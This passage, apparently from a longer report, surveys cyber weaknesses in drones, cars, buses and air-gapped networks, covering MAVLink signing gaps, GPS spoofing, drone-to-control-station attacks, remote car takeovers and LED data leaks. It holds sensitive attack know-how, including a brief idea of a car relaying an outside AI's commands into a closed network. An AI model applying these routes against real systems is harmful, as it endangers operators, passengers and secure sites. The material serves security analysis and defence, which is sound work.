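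The MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft in flight, shows why it matters which version is tested. The Navy wanted to use prototype flights to support a decision on advancing the programme. DOT&E objected that the prototype had different communications and network design, and that its control station came from Boeing, whereas the Navy will use one with Lockheed Martin equipment. A cyber test of the prototype would have missed many of the real aircraft's entry points. The first of the newer test aircraft arrived only in May 2025, too late for a verdict that year.

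The Triton, a large surveillance drone, has been in service since 2023 without completing its main operational test. The Navy has since introduced five more versions. DOT&E has made an initial assessment of how well the Triton withstands cyber attack, but the findings are classified.

These four cases show that armed forces can put uncrewed vehicles into service, or come close to it, before the public can know whether they are easier to hack than crewed ones. The cases do not show that they are. Test methods are also still developing. DOT&E held three working groups during the year on how to assess systems that use AI, and it has asked for simulated ranges to test the hardware and software of autonomous systems.

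### Fewer people to supervise the tests

On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list that year. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

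Staff told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They had lost colleagues to the cuts, which gave them a reason to say this, and GAO's summary covers testing in general, with no figures for cyber tests. The one direct cyber example is from August 2025, when a test organisation assessed the security of the Pentagon's cloud-based office software. DOT&E was too short of staff to observe and planned to review the written results instead. The software is not a weapon, and DOT&E does not link the shortage to the May order.

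The Pentagon is trying to buy weapons faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes growing use of a purchasing route meant to take no more than five years. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive programmes using it. DOT&E staff fear that the armed forces could choose this route to avoid some operational tests.

Testing can lag behind on the fast route, as it did for a new Army air-defence launcher. Testers examined the launcher and its missile magazine for cyber weaknesses but did not test the whole unit, which also includes a radar and a command post, so DOT&E could not say whether the system would survive a cyber attack. The Army sent prototypes to South Korea in the same financial year.

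### How far the results apply

DOT&E selects programmes for oversight because they are expensive, politically important or critical in war, so the tested weapons are not a random sample, and a cheap drone may never be selected. Before about 2014, some programme offices also tried to avoid cyber tests. Expensive weapons may have more flaws than simple ones because they contain more software and connections, or fewer because they have larger security budgets. GAO cautioned that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones.

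The results also cover only American weapons. Other countries' weapons may have different designs and suppliers, so the American failure rates are a poor guide to them. The United States has had a cyber security working group with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand since December 2022, which covers joint weapons, but DOT&E describes the group's aims without giving any findings.

Few of the tested systems are autonomous, as far as outsiders can tell. Any weapon could have unchanged passwords and ignored alarms, and an uncrewed vehicle's control station could easily have both. But readers cannot tell from these results whether autonomy makes a weapon more vulnerable. To find out, testers would have to attack similar crewed and uncrewed vehicles from the same starting position and publish the comparison.

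Exploiting a flaw in war is also much harder than finding it in a test. Testers know where the weapon is and have permission to approach it. An enemy has to find a way in, hope that nobody has repaired the flaw, and cause damage at a moment when it matters. Alongside its test results, GAO describes real attacks on targets including a retailer, a credit agency and the government's personnel office, but none on a weapon in combat. However, testers have to stop when an attack becomes dangerous. One team had to end a test because of safety concerns after only scanning the weapon system, a basic step that most attackers would take.

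## Experiments on drones and their control stations

Civilian researchers can buy a drone, attack it and publish the results, so their reports include details that the Pentagon leaves out, such as the aircraft model and the attacker's starting position. But most of the experiments used consumer or hobby drones, and some gave the attacker a lot of help.

### The command link and MAVLink

Many drones exchange messages with their control stations in a format called MAVLink, which the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use. A drone might send its height and battery charge, and the station might send an order to land. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains that the first version of MAVLink had no encryption and no way to check who had sent a message, so anyone who could transmit on the same frequency could command the drone.

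By 2014 American researchers had carried out field attacks on the radio link between an ArduPilot autopilot and Mission Planner, a popular control program. They could read and alter unprotected messages and disrupt the link, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the radio's settings.

MAVLink 2 added optional message signing, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes. The drone and the station share a secret key. The sender runs the key, the message and the time through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a number from which nobody can practically recover the original. It attaches the first 48 bits of the result to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. An attacker without the key who guesses the 48 bits at random has a 1 in 2^48 chance, or about 1 in 281 trillion, so at 1,000 guesses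 a second it would take about 9,000 years on average to succeed. The receiver also rejects any message with an earlier time than the last one on that link, which stops an attacker from replaying a recorded command.

PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* states that signing is off by default and that turning it on gives no protection until the drone also has a key. In March 2026 this default was added to the public catalogue of software flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the entry as published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, because an outsider who can reach the MAVLink interface of a drone without signing can run commands on its computer. The score measures how much damage the flaw could do and how easily, not how often attackers use it. *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the defence industry,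 transport and emergency services among the sectors concerned.

Even when signing is on, it does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read the drone's position. PX4 always accepts three kinds of unsigned message, including warnings of nearby aircraft, because the devices that send them may not support signing. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* adds that connections using the older version of MAVLink have no protection, and that signing affects only whether the autopilot obeys a command, not the reports a drone sends to its station.

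The signing key is another weak point. PX4 stores it on the drone's memory card, where anyone who captures the aircraft can read it. PX4 also uses the same key for everything that communicates, including the control station and any camera with its own computer. MAVLink allows a different key for each connection, so software developers could change this. For now, signing blocks attackers who lack the key but offers little protection against a drone or accessory that an attacker already controls. Some hobby radios add their own encryption, but *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* points out that they too use one fixed key for every radio on the network.

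Signing messages does not prevent jamming. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks against Micro Aerial Drones*, from Florida International University, describes attacks on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone that does not use MAVLink. The attacker is within a kilometre, has a clear line of sight and never touches the aircraft, but can practise on an identical one beforehand. After identifying the drone's radio address and channel, the attacker can disrupt the flight or take control. Results from a laboratory drone like this are a poor guide to aircraft with well-protected radios.

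Signing also does not cover attacks that bypass the command link. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2025) analysed ArduPilot's control software on a small multirotor. Besides false commands, they examined tampering with the drone's settings, weaknesses in how the software handles errors, and sensor spoofing, which gives the autopilot false information without sending it any MAVLink messages.

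### Satellite navigation and the captured RQ-170

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. In 2012 civilian GPS signals included nothing to prove their origin, so a receiver could not distinguish a good imitation from a real signal. That June a University of Texas team led by the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys tested imitation signals on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. From more than half a kilometre away, the team sent false signals that made the hovering drone calculate that it was rising. The drone descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground.

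The trial showed that an outsider could move a flying drone without tampering with its command link or software. But the team knew exactly where the drone was, had permission to transmit and chose an aircraft that relied on civilian GPS. Pushing a drone off its position is also easier than steering it to a chosen landing site.

Six months earlier, Iran had displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone. *Are drones the next target for hackers?* gives the Iranian account of the capture. The Iranians said their jamming blocked the command link, which made the aircraft switch to autopilot, and also cut off the encrypted GPS signals that American military drones normally use. They said the drone then searched for unencrypted signals, which Iran could imitate. Humphreys was among those who doubted this account, and the article presents the later Texas work as proof that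 he had been wrong.

The Texas trial supports only the last step of the Iranian account, in which a receiver already using civilian signals accepts false ones. The earlier steps depend on facts about the RQ-170 that the United States has never published, including whether its receiver would fall back on civilian signals and how much its autopilot relied on inertial sensors. These sensors track an aircraft's movements without any outside signal, so they could have exposed a sudden jump in position, though a slow drift would be harder to catch. Iran would also have had to follow a stealthy aircraft closely enough to give it believable false positions.

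*Securing Unmanned Autonomous Systems from Cyber Threats*, a set of slides by Burnett, lists two explanations besides GPS spoofing. The command link may have failed or been jammed, so that the drone crash-landed, or Iran may have taken over the link itself. The first explanation needs the fewest assumptions, and a drone had already lost its link without an enemy's involvement. In 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed reconnaissance helicopter, which then failed to follow its instructions to return to base. It flew straight and level into restricted airspace near Washington, and its operators needed 30 minutes to restore the link.

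The good condition of the RQ-170 somewhat supports Iran's claim of spoofing, because an aircraft that loses its link might be expected to fly home or break up on impact. But a drone flying level on autopilot could also come down fairly gently. Spoofing is possible but unproven, so the case should not count as a confirmed cyber attack on a military drone.

### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

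In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) misled camera-guided drones by attacking the function that lets them follow a person at a constant distance. The attacker is the person being followed and needs only an umbrella with a printed pattern, without a radio or any connection to the drone.

The attack exploits how these drones judge distance. Tracking software draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the pattern makes the software shrink the box to a fraction *r* of the person's height in the frame, the drone responds as though the person were walking away and flies forward until the box regains its original size. Because an object's apparent height is inversely proportional to its distance, this happens at *r* times the starting distance. If the box shrank by half, a drone that started 12 metres away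 would approach to 6 metres.

Some of the patterns were designed to repeat this effect. As the camera approaches and sees more detail, the software locks onto a smaller part of the pattern, so the drone keeps approaching. Xie and colleagues designed these patterns with full knowledge of the tracking software. In tests with a drone they had built themselves, the patterns brought it within half a metre every time, while simpler ones never did, and the paper's headline success rate of 100% comes from these tests. But for safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, rather than flying it, until the box returned to its original size. The tests also took place in a location and with a person that the researchers had already used to design the patterns.

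The tests on three commercial drones are better evidence because the aircraft flew themselves and the researchers did not know how the drones' software worked. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 6 of 10 |
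| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 8 of 10 |

The researchers also drew a Mini 4 Pro closer and caught it with a net gun. At a range of six metres, an attacker could use a projector to interfere with a drone's cameras, although Xie and colleagues did not try this on the commercial models.

There were too few flights to show that the HoverAir is easier to crash than the Neo, since six successes in ten flights is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. Both of those drones also started only two metres away, so they had little distance left to close. The Mini 4 Pro never crashed, and the researchers suspect that it checks its tracking more thoroughly than the two lighter models.

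Only one of the umbrellas, whose pattern happened to resemble a standing person, fooled the commercial drones. The researchers had designed the others to fool a different kind of tracking software, and they suspect that such patterns transfer less well to other systems. In these flights, they did not test the patterns that repeat the shrinking effect, which they had made for software they knew. Because the patterns transfer poorly between systems, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who wanted reliable results would probably have to take apart the particular drone model first.

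Software that looks for suspicious tracking may not help much. One published defence checks whether the box moves over time as a pedestrian would. On recorded video, it flagged 60.7% of the basic attacks but only 2.8% of those the researchers had redesigned to evade it. They reported the problem to the manufacturers before publishing.

### A drone that attacks its own control station

Experiments so far have targeted the drone, and research on control stations has usually treated them as a way of reaching it. In 2015, for example, the security researcher Petrovsky described how malware on a station's computer could tap into the radio link and interfere with a drone's route, according to Security Affairs' *Hacking drones by exploiting design flaws*.

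Nick Aleks, founder of the security firm ASEC, told a meeting of PX4 developers in Prague on 9 October 2026 how an infected drone could attack the station that controls it (Aleks, 2026). He argues that the station is a more valuable target than the drone because it is a full computer that holds the mission data, has an operator sitting at it, and may command many other drones.

Aleks examined six open-source projects that handle MAVLink messages. Mission Planner, QGroundControl and MAVProxy are programs for controlling drones, while MAVSDK, MAVROS and DroneKit are toolkits that developers build into their own software. All six had the same kind of flaw at a trust boundary, the point where a program should start checking incoming data instead of assuming it is safe. Aleks counted 14 resulting flaws, two of which allowed a drone to run code of the attacker's choice on the operator's computer,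 giving the attacker full control of it.

The attacker therefore starts with control of one drone, and the experiment does not show how easy it is to get that control. Two recent flaws in PX4 might provide it. PX4 accepts unsigned messages by default, so an outsider who can reach the MAVLink interface can run commands on the aircraft. NVD's *CVE-2026-32709 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a separate error that let any device on the link read, change or delete files on a PX4 flight computer without a password. PX4's developers have corrected this error, but drones with older software may still have it. An attacker could also tamper with an update or a spare part before the drone ever flies.

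Message signing would do little to stop the second step. ArduPilot's signing does not apply to reports from the drone to the station, the direction this attack takes. Even a station that required signatures would accept messages from the infected drone, because the drone holds the shared key and can sign them correctly. Checking the signature would not show whether the contents were safe to process. Discussing Aleks's talk in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, Laskov (2026) similarly writes that an infected drone can attack other drones or the station because they already trust it to some extent.

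The result also weakens the case for software diversity. In the hypothetical army with 20 software designs, diversity helped only because flaws in different designs were independent. The six projects that Aleks examined are separate software, yet their developers all made the same mistake about what to trust. An army that used all six would have had much less protection than six designs with independent flaws would have given. The three toolkits could spread the mistake further, into products whose makers may not know that they depend on the faulty code.

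Aleks is particularly worried about fleets, in which a handful of people supervise dozens or hundreds of aircraft. A weak station becomes more dangerous as its fleet grows. Suppose each drone independently has a 1% chance of becoming infected during an operation. A station that controls one drone then has a 1% chance of facing an infected aircraft, while a station that controls 100 has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who takes over the station can also reach the other 99 drones, since they take their orders from it. Real infections would probably be less independent, because the same bad update might reach every drone at once.

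This work matters for isolated networks because it uses a returning vehicle to carry the attack. An attacker who cannot get near a guarded control room may be able to reach one of its drones several kilometres away, and the drone then communicates with the control room as part of its normal work. Reports of malware in Ukrainian drones, discussed in a later section, suggest that soldiers have had related ideas.

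How far such an attack could spread depends on the station's other connections. A station with a live radio link to a drone may be part of a closed network, so code that takes over the station would already be inside that network. If the station stands alone and staff use removable media to carry its photographs and logs to an air-gapped network, the code must also infect the files or the memory stick. Aleks's experiments covered only the step from drone to station.

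In principle, a drone that flies regularly could also bring new instructions into an isolated network on one flight and take stolen data out on the next. Most of the malware that ESET studied depended on people carrying USB drives in and out, and a drone makes the same kind of round trip. Nobody has demonstrated such transfers with a compromised control station, and the code would have to survive every time staff wiped or updated the aircraft.

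The finding that all six projects share one flaw comes from Aleks's own audit, and the abstract of the talk does not identify which projects the two takeovers affect. The claim is still believable, because software that decodes complicated messages has been a common source of security flaws for decades, and developers of hobby programs had little reason to expect an attack from their own aircraft. The code is open, so the projects' developers and other researchers can check the findings. Fixing the 14 flaws would close these routes of attack, but every station would still need to decode what its drones send.

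### How far the results apply to military drones

Military drones vary widely in how well they are secured. Janes, the defence publisher, contrasts consumer drones, most of which have only basic security, with large military aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which have strong encryption and secure radio links. An attacker who can take over a hobby drone by transmitting unsigned commands would not have such an easy way into a Reaper.

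Armies buy civilian quadcopters in large numbers and adapt them for reconnaissance, artillery spotting and bombing. The adapted drones keep the original model's flaws unless somebody fixes them. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, in its announcement of a talk on the security of the open-source autopilot PX4, says it is used in machines ranging from self-driving trucks to military-grade drones. The Dronecode Foundation, which supports PX4 and the MAVLink message format, has a working group on a military version of MAVLink that would let drones and equipment from competing makers work together. A common format would help armies change cameras or radios quickly, but a mistake in widely shared code could affect several manufacturers.

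Of these experiments, the Texas trial applies least directly to military drones, because the large ones use encrypted satellite signals. It is relevant if jamming can force a large drone onto civilian signals, as Iran claimed, or if the drone is a cheap model that uses only civilian signals.

FlyTrap would be more useful against the small drones that soldiers or police use to follow people on foot than against high-altitude surveillance aircraft or drones that explode on contact. Xie and colleagues designed it for drones that follow someone from within about 20 metres, although their video tests suggest that it might work at 30 or 40. A camera on an aircraft several kilometres up would pick up little of the umbrella's pattern. A drone meant to explode on contact is already flying at its target, so drawing it towards the umbrella would help it hit the person holding it.

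Aleks's attack may carry over to military drones better than the others, since it starts from a drone that the station already trusts. Encrypting the link would not stop it, because the encryption would protect the attacker's messages as well as the genuine ones. Janes warns that even advanced military drones are vulnerable if an attacker compromises their software updates, control stations or suppliers. A military station may use different programs from the six that Aleks examined, and partitioned software could limit the damage if one of them failed. Only a test with an infected military drone could establish whether those programs check data from their own aircraft more carefully, and the Pentagon has published no such test.

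## Experiments on cars, buses and their remote services

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, each controlling one part, such as the brakes, the door locks or the headlights. Many of them exchange messages over a CAN bus (controller area network), a shared pair of wires on which every computer receives every message. A basic CAN message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it, so the brake computer can't tell a genuine command from a fake one. The first version of MAVLink had the same weakness. But the CAN bus has no radio, so a distant attacker has to get in through a device connected to it.

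Two parts of the car provide most of its outside connections. The telematics unit contains a mobile-phone modem, which the maker uses to send updates and commands and to collect fault reports. The entertainment unit, or head unit, runs the screen and usually has Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. A separate driver-assistance computer reads the cameras and radar, and sends steering and braking commands over the internal network when the car parks itself or stays in its lane.

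An attacker who takes over a vehicle's modem may still be unable to control the steering. Many designs include a gateway, a small computer that passes only certain kinds of message from the outward-facing parts to the control network. The attacker may need a separate flaw to get past each barrier, and then has to imitate commands convincingly while the genuine computers keep sending their own. The number of barriers varies by model, and the best-known car hack was on a model with few.

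### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

In 2010 researchers from two American universities injected messages into a car's CAN bus and changed the speedometer display, shut off the engine and interfered with the brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that kind of access could simply cut a cable. A year later the same groups got in from outside, through the telematics unit, the Bluetooth software and the radio's MP3 player, but they didn't name the car or publish the details.

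Valasek and Miller (2015), who give this history in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, wanted to show the same thing openly on a car that anyone could buy. They had compared the internal layouts of many vehicles and chose the Jeep Cherokee because it had a large attack surface, a simple layout and many computer-controlled functions, and because they could afford it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how many other models would have been as easy to attack.

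The Jeep's radio was connected to two CAN buses, one mainly for comfort features such as heated seats and the other for the engine, brakes and steering. Valasek and Miller had expected control of the radio to give them access to both, but its main chip could not send CAN messages by itself, so they had to put modified firmware on a second chip that could. Once they had done so, nothing in the network's layout blocked their access to the steering.

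The researchers could attack the Jeep over the Sprint mobile network from anywhere in the United States. *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public security warning from the CERT Coordination Center, summarises the effects. The researchers disabled the transmission while the Jeep was moving, and it then needed a restart. At lower speeds they could stop the engine, and apply or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

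Driver assistance made some of these attacks possible. Valasek and Miller explain that steering computers began to accept commands over the CAN bus because automatic parking and lane keeping required it. A car without those features has no such commands for an attacker to imitate. A driverless car has to accept them at every speed, so an attacker who got onto its control network could do more than Valasek and Miller could in the Jeep. This supports the claim that autonomy adds risk more firmly than most of Vignard's comparisons do, although it applies only after the attacker has passed the other barriers.

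Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and Sprint blocked the traffic the attack relied on. An attacker then had to be close to a car that lacked the update. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no criminal hack of its vehicles. The CERT Coordination Center advised all manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and telematics units, or to carefully limit the connections between them.

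### What contestants broke in 2025 and 2026

Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest that pays security researchers for zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker) in vehicle equipment. In January 2025 the organisers paid $886,250 for 49 zero-days, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Ends with 49 New Zero-Days*. The targets were mostly entertainment units and electric car chargers, and nobody attacked a whole vehicle. A year later the contest paid $1,047,000 for 76 zero-days, as Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*.

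The 55% increase doesn't mean that cars became less secure, because the count depends on which devices the organisers include, how many teams enter and how long they prepare. The average payment per flaw also fell, from about $18,100 to about $13,800. Childs's list of results from the last day of the 2026 contest may be more informative. All 13 attempts were on chargers or on entertainment units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony, and all succeeded at least partly. In seven, the team used a flaw that someone else had already found. If teams working separately keep finding the same flaws, criminals could probably find them too.

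These contests provide good evidence that skilled people can break into the outer layer of a car's electronics, but much weaker evidence that they can reach the brakes. A contestant who takes over an entertainment unit on a table, with no gateway or control network behind it, has completed roughly the first stage of the Jeep attack. Repairs are uneven. Alpine declined to fix flaws from the 2024 contest, and contestants found the same unit still vulnerable in 2025.

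### One website, a whole fleet

An attacker can bypass a car's electronics by going through its manufacturer. Manufacturers run websites and phone apps that let owners, dealers and support staff send commands to cars, and the cars accept these commands as genuine.

In November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah looked for flaws in Subaru's system. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that the customers' app seemed well protected, so they turned to a website for employees, where a flaw let them take over a staff account. With it they could find a customer's car by surname and postcode or by number plate, then start, stop, lock, unlock or locate it anywhere in the United States, Canada or Japan. With a friend's permission they added themselves as users of her car and unlocked it, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and Curry says nobody had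 misused it.

Other carmakers had flaws similar to Subaru's. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* describes a vulnerable platform used by more than 1,000 American dealerships of one unnamed carmaker. In *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US*, Eaton Zveare (2025), who found the problem, traces it to two flaws. The platform required an invitation but did not check invitations properly. CyberInsider's *Web portal flaws allowed hackers to remotely unlock cars across the U.S* adds that an outsider could have used the platform to unlock cars. SecurityWeek also mentions a 2024 flaw in a website for Kia owners that exposed millions of cars, and a 2023 study by Curry and six colleagues that found ways into the systems of 16 carmakers.

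A staff account that reaches every model is a shared weakness, like a fleet's update server, so putting different software in each model would not help. The danger is much smaller when an attacker has to approach each car. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* describes an accessory flaw that affects a huge number of vehicles, but a thief has to be within Bluetooth range of each one to unlock its doors.

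The commands Curry lists do not include steering or braking, so an attacker could have tracked and burgled Subarus but not crashed them. The websites are also hard to secure because many employees need broad access. Curry points out that a young employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm. An intruder using that employee's account would be hard to tell apart from the employee.

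### Driverless taxis and remote help

Owners can already move some private cars with a phone. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report, mentions an American investigation into crashes of Teslas that their owners had summoned with an app. If the maker's servers relay such instructions, a flaw like Subaru's could let an outsider move the car.

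Driverless taxis depend more heavily on their operators. When a Waymo taxi encounters something its software can't interpret, such as a blocked lane, it can send a request for advice to an employee. Waymo says that these employees do not steer and that the software can reject their suggestions. Under that arrangement, someone who took over an employee's account could misdirect a taxi but not swerve it into traffic. A system that allows full remote driving would give an intruder far more control.

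An attacker might find it easier to interrupt remote help than to imitate it, and the interruption might be enough to cause trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets, partly because so many requests for human confirmation came in at once. No attacker was involved, but the effect resembled the part of the RAND scenario in which hijacked vehicles obstruct roads.

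### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, wanted to know what a bus maker could do through its own connection to a bus. In 2025 it had specialists examine two electric buses in a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

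Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the bus maker Yutong could reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, which removed this risk but also meant that VDL could not repair a flaw remotely. Specialists also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies used. Outsiders might therefore also have been able to misuse access intended for the maker, but the platform's provider has since fixed the flaws.

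Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said its telematics unit has no physical connection to safety-critical systems such as steering, propulsion or brakes. It added that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

Ruter's and Yutong's accounts agree more than the headlines suggested. Both say that nobody can drive the bus remotely, but a bus without power will not move even if the attacker never touches the motor controls. The accounts conflict over updates because Ruter found a connection to the battery and power systems, which are not on Yutong's list of functions. Ruter's finding carries more weight because it comes from an examination of the vehicle. But Ruter described what the connection would allow and did not report using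 it to shut down a bus.

Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reproduces a social media post claiming that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses. Ruter's published findings do not support this claim. By contrast, electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) argued that the bus's systems were not concealed as one would expect a secret back door to be. That is reasonable evidence against a hidden device, but a maker could misuse an openly documented connection just as well.

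The comparison with VDL shows little about Chinese buses in particular, because one bus was new and the other was older and had no remote updates. Movia, the transport company for the Copenhagen region, later asked the accountancy firm EY to assess the Chinese and European electric buses on its routes. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks and no grounds for considering Chinese buses less secure in general. However, EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). A maker's answers are weak evidence of what it could do if it chose to break its promises.

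The size of the fleet matters more than any single bus. About half of the buses in the Helsinki region are electric, about half of those are Yutongs, and the city would reportedly use buses to evacuate people in an emergency. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that some Finnish operators have already disconnected theirs. This removes remote fault diagnosis and may make warranty repairs harder. Ruter preferred to filter and delay incoming signals, which was practical because the bus had only one connection to its critical systems. It expects this to become harder as driver assistance and autonomy make buses' systems more tightly integrated.

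### What a parked car could pick up

In September 2026 an Australian television programme showed a security researcher listening through the microphones of a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese plug-in hybrid pickup. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), the researchers' own account, explains that they installed software on the entertainment unit by hand because they wanted to simulate the access a manufacturer has, not find a way to break in from outside. The software let them listen and track the car's location over the internet.

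The researchers did not reach the cameras, because the entertainment unit's software kept its more sensitive functions separate. They had not tried to gain higher privileges, so a more determined attacker might have got further. To switch off the headlights and start the wipers, they had to connect a small computer to the car's wiring. That test showed what could happen if an attacker controlled a computer on the CAN bus, but not that an attacker could reach the bus from the entertainment unit.

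According to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026), BYD objected that the driver has to accept an on-screen prompt before an application can use the microphone or location. It also promised an update to close the route that the researchers had used. The prompt gives some protection against a stalker who secretly installs an application, but less against the manufacturer, which writes the operating system and could presumably leave the prompt out.

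For an organisation with an isolated network, the most immediate risk from such a car is probably to its staff. A microphone in the cabin can record two engineers discussing their work on the way home, and location data can identify who those engineers are. The Subaru website held a year of positions for each car, accurate to within five metres and updated whenever the engine started, and Curry retrieved about 1,600 positions for one car. Anyone with that access could have listed the Subarus that parked at a particular base every weekday and then found their owners' names and addresses.

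A car has a large advantage over a drone in reaching a closed network because it can stay within range for much longer. If the network's Wi-Fi reaches 100 metres in every direction, a car driving through the middle at 50 kilometres an hour is within range for about 14 seconds. The same car parked there for an eight-hour shift is within range 2,000 times as long. It also has a big battery and a permanent mobile connection, so it could relay an outside AI's commands for much longer than a small drone could. An employee who knows nothing of the attack would drive the car through the gate every morning, much as an infected drone returns to its owner.

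But the attacker would still need a weakness in the closed network's radio link and software in the car that could exploit it. Against an air-gapped network, the car could only serve as a receiver for a covert channel. Neither the Shark 6 researchers nor Curry tried any of this. The closest they came was when the Shark 6 team removed the car's SIM card and connected the car to the internet through a mobile hotspot instead. This shows that removing the SIM card may not fully disconnect a car that can join other networks.

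Officials have been more worried than these results alone justify. Surveillance was one of the concerns behind the Ruter test, but the bus's cameras were offline. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, says Ruter found Yutong's buses to be a national security risk, a stronger claim than any in Ruter's own summary. Finland's security service says China constantly seeks openings for cyber operations against Western countries, and some armed forces keep certain cars away from their bases. These are judgements about what a government might order a company to do, so examining a vehicle cannot confirm or refute them.

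Spies can bring radio equipment close to a building without hacking a car. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of a hire car, parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A compromised car would be more useful where a stranger's car could not park, such as inside a site's fence, but the attacker would be limited to the antennas and radios that the manufacturer had fitted.

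## Experiments in reaching isolated computers from a drone

An air-gapped computer has no antenna or cable that an outsider could use, but it still gives off light, sound, heat and stray radio waves. A program can vary these to send data, for example by blinking a light for every 1 and leaving it dark for every 0, or by keeping the memory chips busy and idle in the same pattern. A camera or antenna outside picks up the pattern, and the attacker converts it back into data. A drone can carry the camera to a window that nobody could see into from the ground.

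However, the program that sends the signals must already be on the isolated computer, and the drone does not install it. In *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) divide their attack into infecting the computer and receiving its signals, but they tested only the reception.

### A hard-drive light on the third floor

Most computers have a small light that flickers when the hard drive is working. A program can make this light flash by reading from the drive in short bursts, though it can't switch the light on directly. An ordinary user's program has permission to read from the drive this way, and people are so used to the flicker that they would probably not notice a change.

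One evening in early 2017, a small quadcopter took off from a car park at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and pointed its camera at a light on a desktop computer in a third-floor office. An article on the university's website describes the flight and says the light can send 4,000 bits a second, or nearly a megabyte every half hour. Guri and colleagues reached that speed with a light sensor directly in front of the computer, at distances from zero to several metres, not with the drone.

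Video cameras are much slower because they take a limited number of pictures a second, and the tests needed two pictures per bit. Most of the cameras tested managed 15 bits a second. A smartphone reached 60, and the fastest, an action camera, reached 120. The paper gives no separate rate for the drone's camera. If it performed like the others, the drone received data at 3% of the headline speed or less.

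The distance is also uncertain. At night the team could identify the signals from outside the building at 20 metres, but they did not report a data rate at that distance. In daylight they measured the light only from inside the room, three to five metres away. They suggest that a drone could carry a larger light sensor with a magnifying lens. This might allow faster data rates, but the drone would have to keep the sensor pointed at a tiny light while hovering.

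Faster signals are also easier to hide. Above about 400 blinks a second, people can't see the flicker, but an ordinary video camera can't capture the individual blinks either. An attacker using a standard drone camera therefore needs slow blinks, which someone in the office could see but might mistake for normal activity.

The lights on network equipment can also leak data. *xLED* (2017) reports a rate of more than 1,000 bits a second from a single light on a router or switch. The attacker still needs a clear view of the light, and organisations often keep this equipment in cupboards or windowless rooms.

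### Infrared signals through security cameras

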